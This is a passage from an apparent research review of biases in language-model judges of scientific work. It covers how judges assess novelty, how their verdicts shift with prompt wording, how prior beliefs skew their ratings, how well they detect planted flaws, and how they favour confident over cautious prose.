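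The AI papers may also differ in ways the regressions leave out. Users choose the policy area and can ask for a safer or more adventurous question, and the lab may have improved the system over time. If later papers were both better and on more familiar topics, ratings would rise with literature support even if familiarity had no effect on them. Comparing papers made with the same settings and the same version of the system would reduce this problem.

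### What data would settle the question

Zampa recommends adding human papers of all quality levels, including unpublished and rejected work. This would reduce the effect of journal selection and provide human papers as weak as the typical AI paper. If these weaker papers showed no advantage for familiar topics either, a bias that affects only weak work would be a less likely explanation.

Confirming a difference of 34 Elo points between the slopes would take more AI papers as well as more human ones, because the AI slope is also very uncertain. With ratings as noisy as they are now, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size would require roughly 5,000 AI papers and 300 human ones. Playing more matches per paper could lower these numbers by making the ratings less noisy.

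A second judge could rate the same papers. As in Thelwall's comparison of two judges, clearly different slopes would show that at least one judge is biased, but matching slopes wouldn't show that either is fair.

The verifier's results could help show whether agents do better work on well-supported topics. They probably do if their papers on those topics contain fewer severe errors. A human would need to check a sample of the errors, because an AI verifier may be better at spotting mistakes on familiar topics.

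Blind rankings by economists would be the most direct test. The lab planned from the start to run human evaluations once it had 1,000 papers. Economists could compare pairs of AI papers with equal tournament ratings, one on a familiar topic and one on an unfamiliar topic. If the judge overrates papers on familiar topics, the economists should tend to prefer the paper on the unfamiliar topic, because only the other paper's rating would be inflated.

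If the economists preferred the familiar paper, the result would be harder to interpret. They might share the judge's bias, or the familiar paper might be better. Tournament ratings are noisy, so if familiar papers are better on average, a familiar paper will often be better than an unfamiliar paper with the same rating.

If the judge's bias explained the entire 45-point effect, and the economists were as consistent as the judge, the economists would choose the unfamiliar paper about 56% of the time. The test would also need nearly 500 independent comparisons to distinguish that rate from an even split.

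## Conventional framing and the judgement of novelty

The judge in the economics tournament is instructed to reward novel questions, which it can do only if it can distinguish a new idea from one that merely sounds new. Its verdict may also depend on whether the work follows the field's conventional framing. If so, it could rank a generated proposal that copies this framing but contains no new idea above an unconventionally framed paper that does contain one.

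### What reviewers mean by novelty

Reviewers call a contribution novel when it adds something that earlier work doesn't contain. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, compared the definitions that researchers have used. The addition can be a new piece of knowledge, but it can also be a new combination of known pieces or a known method applied in a new context. Many researchers use "originality" to mean the same thing. Schopf and Färber divide novelty into five levels:

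| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everything in the idea already exists |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work |
| 3 | Known approaches in a new combination or context, or a small improvement |
| 4 | Something that existing work doesn't contain |
| 5 | Highly innovative, and might open a new line of research |

Novelty depends on how an idea relates to earlier work, so nobody can establish it from the text alone. An account of a routine drug trial written in the vocabulary of military logistics has unfamiliar wording but isn't novel. The first beetle count on a small island, made with ordinary traps, has a rare topic but adds only a little to earlier work. A tenth paper arguing that exercise doesn't lower blood pressure reaches a conclusion that most of the field rejects, but nine earlier papers argued for it too.

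Novel work can also be conventional. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) distinguishes novel papers from disruptive ones, which make other researchers abandon their earlier direction, and notes that a novel paper may extend an existing line of work. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes research that linked scientific impact to unusual combinations within otherwise conventional knowledge.

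The novelty of an old method described in new vocabulary is hard to judge. Suppose a proposal introduces "precedent resonance" to predict which patients will return to hospital. For each new patient, it finds the 20 most similar past patients and counts how many returned. This is the nearest-neighbour method, which dates from the 1950s. A judge will overrate the proposal if it treats new words as new ideas. If it penalises unpredictable wording instead, it may give roughly the right score for the wrong reason. Experts could also disagree about the score, since the proposal might deserve a 3 instead of a 1 if nobody had used the method on hospital returns before.

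A literature search may not expose the old method, because a search for "precedent resonance" would find nothing. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, notes that a claim of novelty looks well supported whenever a search finds no close match, whereas a reviewer who denies novelty has to find a specific earlier paper. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a related problem in which vague claims went unchallenged because they were too general for a search to match.

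This worry already applies in practice to generated research proposals. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), experts compared such proposals with earlier papers and scored the overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two existing papers point by point). Gupta and Pruthi concluded that generated research may be less novel than people had thought.

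### Scores that bunch in the middle

Schopf and Färber built the RINoBench benchmark from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave novelty scores. They kept papers whose scores differed by at most one point, and had a language model reduce each paper to a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. Further filtering left 1,381 ideas, each with about 25 abstracts of related work. Seven models then assigned each of the 277 ideas in a test set to one of five novelty levels.

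The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five levels, on a scale from 0 to 100. A level's F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the ideas that belong at that level and rarely puts other ideas there. GPT-5 scored highest, with 17.2. The other two rows below can be calculated from the number of test ideas at each level.

| How the levels were chosen | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Average error in levels (lower is better) |
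|---|---|---|
| By GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Always level 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| At random | about 18 | 1.44 |

GPT-5 matched the reviewers' levels no better than random guessing on one measure, and did slightly worse than always answering 3 on the other. The models mostly chose levels 3 and 4. None of them identified any of the 15 ideas at level 1, and GPT-5 also missed all 34 at level 5. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also found that models gave many research ideas nearly identical, middling ratings.

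Some of the mismatch may come from the labels. The ICLR reviewers rated "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", and Schopf and Färber averaged these ratings and divided the range into the five levels. A new but unimportant idea could therefore have a low label, and a judge that followed its instructions and called the idea novel would be marked wrong.

Bunched scores can also rank ideas correctly, which neither measure in the table would show. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) gives some reason to think they might. The scores of a judge called RAG-Novelty had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores on 200 papers from the same two years, half rated high for technical novelty and half rated low. However, separating the extremes is easier than assigning exact levels. ICLR had also accepted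 88 of the 100 high-novelty papers and rejected 99 of the 100 low-novelty ones, so a judge that recognised good papers would have done well without assessing novelty. The reviews are probably in the models' training data, too.

### Reading a judgement from inside the model

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found that newer models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 got the highest macro-F1, 17.1, but neither it nor GPT-5.4 ever correctly gave a score of 1 or 5. Opus 4.5's written reasons, however, included 80% of the points reviewers made about what was already known and 69% of their points about what was new. Schopf and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning contained better judgements than their scores did.

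The overlap in reasons is weaker evidence than it seems. For every point that reviewers made about existing work, Opus 4.5 made about 1.4 that they hadn't, so its list could match most of theirs simply because it was longer. A judge can also list the right points and still misjudge how much each one matters.

Schopf and colleagues tried to extract a better judgement from the models' internal states. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In their method, the model first reads the idea, the related work and descriptions of the five levels without their numbers, and reasons about which description fits. When the reasoning ends, the researchers take the hidden state h from the last layer at the last token. A small classifier, trained on ideas whose levels are known, gives each level k a probability:

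P(k) = exp(wk·h + bk) / [exp(w1·h + b1) + ... + exp(w5·h + b5)]

Here wk is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and wk·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant bk makes a level more or less likely overall. If the five totals wk·h + bk were 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2, level 5 would have a probability of about 50% and the classifier would choose it. The researchers then add the description of that level to the language model's output, and the model continues from there with a justification. Training changes only the classifier, not the language model.

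Across nine open-weight models, the method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best alternative for each model. This gain is relative, comparable to a rise from 18 to 22. The highest score, from Gemma 3 27B, was only 25.2. But the method spread the verdicts more evenly, and most of the models now identified some ideas at level 1.

It's less clear that the classifier detects a judgement the model has already reached. Schopf and colleagues also applied it at other points, and macro-F1 averaged over the nine models was about 20 at the first token of the reasoning, 19 halfway through and 22 at the end. If the reasoning had produced the judgement, the classifier should have done much worse at the start. It may instead respond to features, such as an idea's topic or type of contribution, that happened to correlate with ratings at those two conferences. A classifier trained on reviewers'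 scores could then reproduce any preference the reviewers had for familiar work.

### Generated questions and the language of gaps

Schopf and colleagues tested ideas from human papers, but judges inside research systems mostly score ideas that models wrote. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared the two kinds of ideas. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

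Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work. On each criterion, Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the authors' question with the highest-scoring of the five from a model. When the judges saw one question at a time, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases. When they saw the questions together, the share rose to 49.1%.

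Taking the best of five gives the models a large advantage. If all six questions were equally good, and the scores differed only by random error and never tied, one of the model's five would score highest five times out of six. The judges' preference for generated questions therefore doesn't by itself show a bias.

The comparison with human experts is more informative. In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best question, without knowing which was which.

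| Who judged non-obviousness | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Choosing the question with the highest score makes the judges likely to prefer it, but doesn't explain why experts would prefer the other one. Chance could explain the second expert's preference but not the first's. Either expert might have recognised a question from a published paper, which would weaken the blinding. A bias toward machine-written wording doesn't easily explain the judges' choices, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also worded the authors' questions.

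The experts reported that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and tied to the papers the model had read. An invented example is, "Previous studies tested this method only in English and French, so does it also work in German?" Reviewers expect this framing, but almost anyone who had read the earlier studies could have thought of the question. *NovBench* (2026) describes models relying on framing in a similar way when they assess papers. The models' praise came almost entirely from the contributions that the papers claimed for themselves, and sometimes exaggerated those contributions.

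The judges could detect narrowness when asked about it. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means closely tied to a single source, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave even GPT-5.5's broadest questions an average of 1.35, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions. Gemini apparently didn't count this narrowness against the novelty of GPT-5.5's questions.

Measuring novelty as distance from earlier papers would have favoured the generated questions, as the judges did. Sinhahajari and colleagues used embeddings to compare each question with the papers behind it, and found that the authors' questions were closer to those papers than the generated ones.

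### When the prompt changes the verdict

The same judge may also give different answers about which idea is more novel. Sternlicht and colleagues tested six judges (three versions of GPT-5 and three Claude models), changing one part of the set-up at a time.

The labels came from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers explicitly affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A researcher checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if most of its reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with an average rating in the bottom tenth.

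This gave 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges read only the abstracts, from which Opus 4.6 had removed the results. For another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas, each in a single attempt and given only the research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that these ideas were less novel than the praised papers. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor chose the human idea every time.

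The most striking result came from two short prompts for asking the judge which of two ideas was novel. Only one included the statement that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts for 86 of the 154 pairs of human and generated ideas (55.8%), and its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the prompt that didn't mention reviewers.

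This instability doesn't depend on the labels, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Some verdicts may have moved only from a win to a tie, though, which the study counted as a failure. The question also differs slightly between prompts. Mentioning reviewers may lead a judge to look for signs of a successful conference paper, which a generated idea is less likely to have. Sternlicht and colleagues partly tested this by rewriting all the ideas as plans in the same format. The prompts still shifted accuracy in the same directions, and the verdicts became even less stable.

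A prompt that works well for one judge can work badly for another. When the judges assessed human ideas one at a time, removing the definition of novelty raised Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 by 10.3 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 5.9. When judges compared two human ideas, dropping the mention of reviewers changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by 21. Results on human papers also didn't predict results on generated ideas.

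The standard prompt warned judges not to give credit for stringing common methods together. Removing this warning lowered every judge's accuracy on pairs that included a generated idea, but had little effect on most judges' accuracy on human pairs. Generated ideas may therefore gain credit by combining familiar parts in a way that looks inventive, although the abstracts were not sorted by type to check this.

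More reasoning helped little. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less. Giving the judges five abstracts of related work raised accuracy for only some of them, and by no more than 16 points. Sternlicht and colleagues then let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the literature without limit. It got a macro-F1 of 78 on the set with generated ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost about ten times as much.

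Giving judges related work sometimes made them harsher on new combinations of known concepts. In one case, before seeing any related work, a judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients, even though neither paper had combined them.

Other researchers have got better results from retrieval by breaking the task into steps. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, gathers and summarises related work, and compares the two. On 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, it agreed with the reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, well above earlier model-based methods. That is substantial agreement, but its significance depends on how often the reviewers reached the more common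 conclusion, because a system that always gave that conclusion would agree with them just as often.

Opus 4.6 also did fairly well in Sternlicht and colleagues' test of single human ideas, with a macro-F1 of 80.5. But the novel papers were among the conference's best-rated and the others among its worst-rated, so a judge could again have succeeded by recognising quality. Papers that reviewers considered sound but unoriginal, or original but flawed, would be a harder test of whether a judge can assess novelty separately from quality.

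### Arguments the judge disagrees with

A judge's training may also bias it towards orthodox conclusions, which would disadvantage an idea with a heterodox one. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Their 27,756 arguments include strong and weak cases for opposing positions, so they could vary the position while controlling how well it was argued.

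Some of their tests used minimal pairs, texts that differ in one small respect. In one example, a model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, then gave it a 6 after the researchers changed "can" to "cannot". Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither offers evidence. For harmful claims like this one, the average gap between the scores for a claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B.

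Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts to get the models to judge only the rhetoric, but none removed the gap for harmful or false claims. Instructions to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. When a model rated a bare assertion highly, it wrote that the argument lacked evidence in 88% of the explanations the researchers examined.

One objection is that people often do find true statements more persuasive, so a judge that rates them higher may be departing from its instructions, but its ratings still reflect a real difference in persuasiveness. Zahraei and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which truth could not affect the ratings. They invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained one copy of the small model OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him.

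After training, the first copy's rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the second copy's rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples. On average, ratings of unsupported praise rose by about 1.2 points in the first copy and fell by up to 1.7 in the second. Since Anvik doesn't exist, neither copy had learned anything true about him, so the training must have changed the ratings. But the training was intensive, with up to 500 passes through the documents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary models.

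The effect also appeared in longer texts, but its size varied greatly. GPT-4o mini scored well-written essays that argued for harmful stereotypes 2.8 points lower than their counterparts with the same structure, while Llama 3.1 8B scored them only 0.2 points lower. In simulated debates, most of the models scored the speaker defending the true claim higher, even though both speakers' arguments had the same structure.

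A research judge has a better reason to consider whether a claim is plausible. Suppose two studies each find a result that is ten times as likely if the study's hypothesis is true as if it is false. A hypothesis that had a 50% chance of being true before the study now has a 91% chance, but one that started at 1% has only a 9% chance. A judge asked whether the conclusions are true should therefore treat the two studies differently. If the judge is asked how well the studies were done, the starting probabilities shouldn't matter, because the evidence is equally strong in both. The experiments by Zahraei and colleagues suggest that judges may not separate these questions.

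### Preferences that come from the prompt

Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as good evidence, and a judge can favour one side without anyone intending it. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025) tested this with sociology, where rival paradigms use different assumptions and methods. For example, positivists look for measurable regularities in society, while interpretivists study how people create meaning in everyday situations.

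In their first study, GPT-4o mini scored 1,490 articles from eight pairs of paradigms, using the UK assessment's guidelines. They prompted it to be neutral, to follow the article's own paradigm or to follow the rival one, with or without opposing the other side. Scores were lowest on average when the model was told to follow the rival paradigm and oppose the article's own. But ChatGPT had chosen the paradigms and written the searches that found the articles, and a manual check of a sample found that only 66% belonged to their assigned paradigm.

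The second study fixed much of this. Thelwall and colleagues used five better-defined pairs and 3,940 articles, and 87% of the articles in a checked sample matched their assigned paradigm. The prompts no longer named a paradigm. They only described what the model believed and, in some versions, added that it valued the rival belief less. In seven of the ten paradigms, articles got their lowest average score from the prompt that favoured the rival belief and valued theirs less. This penalty was largest for interpretivist articles and absent for Marxist and materialist feminist articles.

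The harm came mainly from judges giving low scores to articles from the opposing paradigm. In the first study, a judge prompted to follow an article's paradigm scored it only slightly higher than a neutral judge did. The written reports never seemed to give the paradigm as the reason for a low score, so an author reading one could not tell that the prompt had caused it.

As Thelwall and colleagues point out, these results don't show that ChatGPT favours a paradigm by default. With the neutral prompt, it gave both sides similar scores in most pairs in the first study. But an organiser could accidentally introduce a preference by, for example, defining rigour as careful measurement in the rubric. That instructs the judge to accept one side's view of good evidence, even if the organiser only meant to explain the term.

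### Overrating the new-looking, underrating the unconventional

Judges can overrate the novelty of generated ideas and still underrate that of unconventional work. An idea looks novel when it has the features a field associates with new ideas, such as a stated gap in the literature and a fresh combination of known methods, and language models are good at producing these features. A paper that questions the field's assumptions may have none of them, because it may reject the literature in which it would normally find a gap.

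Bunched scores would also cause both errors. If a derivative idea that deserves a 1 gets a 3, and an original one that deserves a 5 gets a 4, the gap shrinks from four points to one. Random error or a small bias against the original idea's framing could then reverse their order.

A judge can also recognise novelty but give it little weight in its overall verdict, as models did with the AI safety proposals in TASTE. Underweighting novelty favours derivative papers over original ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that human reviewers of conference papers emphasised novelty and clarity, while GPT-5-mini emphasised empirical rigour and implementation more. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that models often overlooked novelty when listing the weaknesses of rejected papers.

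When experts and models compared the same research questions and abstracts, the models overrated ideas that looked new. This evidence is direct, but it comes only from computer science, includes just 80 pairs that experts compared, and doesn't cover full papers. AI reviewers also differ in how often they call work novel. In *PRISM*, a reviewing system called SEA described contributions as novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview.

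The evidence that judges underrate unconventional work is less direct. Zahraei and colleagues tested short claims, essays and debates, not research papers. Thelwall and colleagues used real articles, but wrote the preference into the prompt. The most direct evidence is that a pairwise ranking of conference papers favoured papers on less unusual topics than human reviewers did. But a paper's topic doesn't determine whether its conclusions are conventional, since a paper on a crowded topic can contradict all other work on it.

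## Work that sounds right but is unsound

A study can be badly done whether its topic is familiar or novel. Research is sound when its methods and evidence support its conclusions, and plausible when the write-up convinces readers that they do, whether or not those readers already agreed with the conclusions. A judge has a plausibility bias if it gives a higher score to the more convincing of two equally sound papers.

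### Convincing is not the same as familiar

Suppose a paper claims that lichens on church roofs record past volcanic eruptions. Hardly anyone has written about this, and a language model would assign the paper's vocabulary a low probability. But the paper explains how the author chose 40 churches, gives a margin of error for every measurement, discusses soot from nearby factories and states that the oldest samples are unreliable. Most readers would trust it, but they could be wrong, because the author may have left out, without saying so, 15 other churches that didn't fit the claim.

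Suppose another paper reports that regular exercise lowers blood pressure. The topic, claim and phrasing are all very familiar. But the abstract gives 240 patients and the results table gives 204, the percentages add up to 112%, and the graph has no labels. A familiarity bias would raise this paper's score, while a plausibility bias would lower it. The study may have been done well and written up in a hurry.

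### What a write-up leaves out

A judge usually sees only the authors' account of their work. A researcher who tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. If the paper reports only that effect, it could match, word for word, a paper by someone who planned and tested a single outcome, and no judge could tell them apart from the text.

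*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues asked auditors to identify which cases from automated research systems had hidden methodological failures. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the files from the research process, they were right 81.5% of the time. Some of the failures were induced for the test, so the figures may differ for ordinary research.

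Without those files, a judge has to rely on signs such as consistent numbers, suitable controls and openly stated limitations. These signs help because careful researchers tend to write careful papers. They probably help less when a language model writes the paper, since it can describe a botched experiment as fluently as a good one.

### Planted flaws

To measure how often judges miss unsound work, researchers need papers with known flaws, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested four language models on 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of their 800 reviews (75.6%), although every article had already passed editorial review. The most lenient model did so for 17.5% of the articles and the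 harshest for all of them.

Hamroun then planted in each manuscript one methodological or statistical flaw chosen to suit the manuscript's field. The best model detected 60.5% of the flaws and the worst detected 17.0%.

These results describe a judge's sensitivity, the share of flawed papers in which it finds the flaw, and its specificity, the share of sound papers it clears. If we treat the published articles as sound and count a call for major revision or rejection as a failure to clear them, the models' specificity ranged from 0% to 82.5% and averaged about 24%.

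That is only a rough measure of specificity. A reviewer may request major revision to get another experiment, without alleging an error, and published articles can contain real errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) without any planted errors. Their own system, Skepthical, raised 106 objections to 15 astrophysics preprints. A panel of models and automatic checks judged only three clearly false, and either confirmed or could not settle each of the others. Some of the harsh reviews in Hamroun's study may therefore have been deserved.

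### Why harshness is no defence

A harsh judge is a safeguard against flawed work only if it marks down flawed papers more than sound ones. The invented figures below are for 100 papers, 20 of them flawed.

| Judge | Flawed papers passed | Sound papers passed | Flawed share of papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Rejects 75% of flawed and sound papers alike | 5 | 20 | 20% |
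| Rejects 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones | 8 | 72 | 10% |

The harsh judge in the middle row accepts fewer flawed papers only because it accepts fewer papers overall. An organiser with 25 places to fill could have done just as well by choosing papers at random. In a tournament, general harshness makes no difference, since a judge that rates both papers poorly still has to pick one.

A harsh review can also criticize the wrong things. Even the best model in Hamroun's study missed 39.5% of the planted flaws. If a judge demands a major revision but overlooks the flaw, the authors can fix everything it listed and resubmit a more convincing paper that still contains the flaw.

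Some judges catch nearly all errors while rejecting little correct work, at least where correctness is easier to define. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models on hardware designs written as code, using a correct and a faulty version of each. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty versions, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. Sensitivity alone would rank GPT-4.1 slightly higher, even though its rejections are much weaker evidence that a design is faulty.

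### How often judges find the flaw

Detection rates vary widely between studies. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misrepresented citations and contradictions between sections. When asked in one sentence for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

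In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so the paper can remain convincing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is hard to say how much of the combined score came from systems simply raising more objections.

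Flaws in reasoning may be harder to find than wrong numbers. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Seven reviewing systems detected between 2% and 27% of the alterations. But four of the seven used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the low rates are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

Human reviewers miss planted flaws too. Dudík mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. A model that misses most flaws may still catch more of them than the reviewers it would replace.

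A planted flaw may not be a fair test, because the change might not harm the study. Ebadian and colleagues had human reviewers check the flaws they planted in machine learning experiments. The reviewers first compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder, or answered "unclear", without seeing which part had changed. They then saw the flaw and rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

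Using natural errors avoids the problem. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models as quality checkers on papers that had been withdrawn from arXiv, a preprint server. An error that leads authors to withdraw a paper is likely to be serious. But a withdrawn paper has no sound version to compare it with, and the withdrawal notice may have been in a model's training data. Corrected papers would supply versions with and without the error, as long as the authors changed little else.

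### Bias, limited skill or a failure to check

A missed flaw doesn't prove plausibility bias. The judge may not understand the method well enough to see the problem, in which case it would miss the flaw however the paper was written. Or it may be capable of finding the flaw but not check for it.

Zubeldia and colleagues found strong evidence that models often fail to look for errors. They gave Claude Code, which could run programs and download papers, either the single-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions for checking a paper. With the same model and tools, the detailed instructions raised the detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. In the astrophysics runs, the agent with the short prompt read each paper and replied without writing any code. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line programs to test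 the papers' claims.

Even then, the agent never downloaded a cited paper to check whether it supported the claim. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 46.7% for Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers. A false statement about another paper's results can fit well in its paragraph, so a judge that doesn't open the source can rely only on its general knowledge and how plausible the sentence sounds.

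General knowledge was more useful in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 58% of the citation errors, compared with only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models are more familiar with the machine learning literature, and that more of the errors planted in that field were detectable without the source. If the first explanation is right, familiarity can count against a paper, because the judge detects mistakes that it would miss in an obscure field. This would partly offset any preference for familiar topics.

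Researchers could separate plausibility bias from limited skill by having judges score a polished and a plain version of the same paper, each with and without the same flaw. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how three judges might respond.

| Judge | Polished, sound | Polished, flawed | Plain, sound | Plain, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the flaw | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sees the flaw but rewards polish | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
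| Misses the flaw only in polished prose | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The judge in the top row lacks skill but has no plausibility bias, since polish never changes its score. The other two are biased. A researcher who tested the judges only on polished papers would see identical scores from the top and bottom judges and wrongly conclude that both lacked the skill to find the flaw. The middle judge would look competent in that test because it takes off two points for the flaw.

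The plain version must not make the flaw more obvious by explaining the method more clearly. Otherwise, the bottom row could mean only that the better explanation helped the judge.

### The same research in confident and cautious prose

The closest existing experiment varies the prose but not the soundness. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to preserve its claims, evidence and structure. In an example from the study's own introduction, studying such effects "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the cautious one.

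Six models then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
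| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

The two versions of the remaining papers tied. All six judges favoured the confident version by more than chance would explain. Average scores differed modestly, but the difference mattered for papers near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

A preference for machine-written text can't explain this, because the same model wrote both versions. The judges also didn't respond to every change of style. When Opus 5 rewrote the papers with features typical of native or non-native English, without introducing grammatical mistakes, none of the six judges showed a statistically significant preference.

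Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three models tested, while removing emphatic words had a clear effect on only one. An ordinary author would therefore gain little by sounding more certain, but hedging as heavily as the cautious versions could lower a paper's score considerably.

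The main objection is that hedging changes what a paper claims. "The drug may lower blood pressure" is a weaker claim than "the drug lowers blood pressure", and a judge could take it as a sign of doubt about the data. On an automatic test of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so part of the difference came from the hedges. But the reviews of the confident versions were also more positive about methodology, even though both versions were meant to report the same evidence, which is what a judge of soundness should mostly consider.

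Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not ask people to score the rewritten papers, so human reviewers might share the models' preference. On the original papers, which people did score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.882 versus 0.835 on the same measure). But it also favoured confident prose by about seven to one, the widest ratio of the six judges. Overall agreement alone would have made it look like the safest choice.

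The experiment shows that confident wording can raise a score. None of the papers had planted flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether confident wording also makes a specific error harder to find.

### When errors barely change the score

A judge can also read an error and barely lower the paper's score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's prose so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, and had three Claude models review it. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

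*PaperAnchor* concludes that the judges found the errors but gave them little weight. However, a judge may copy a false accuracy figure into its summary without detecting that it is false.

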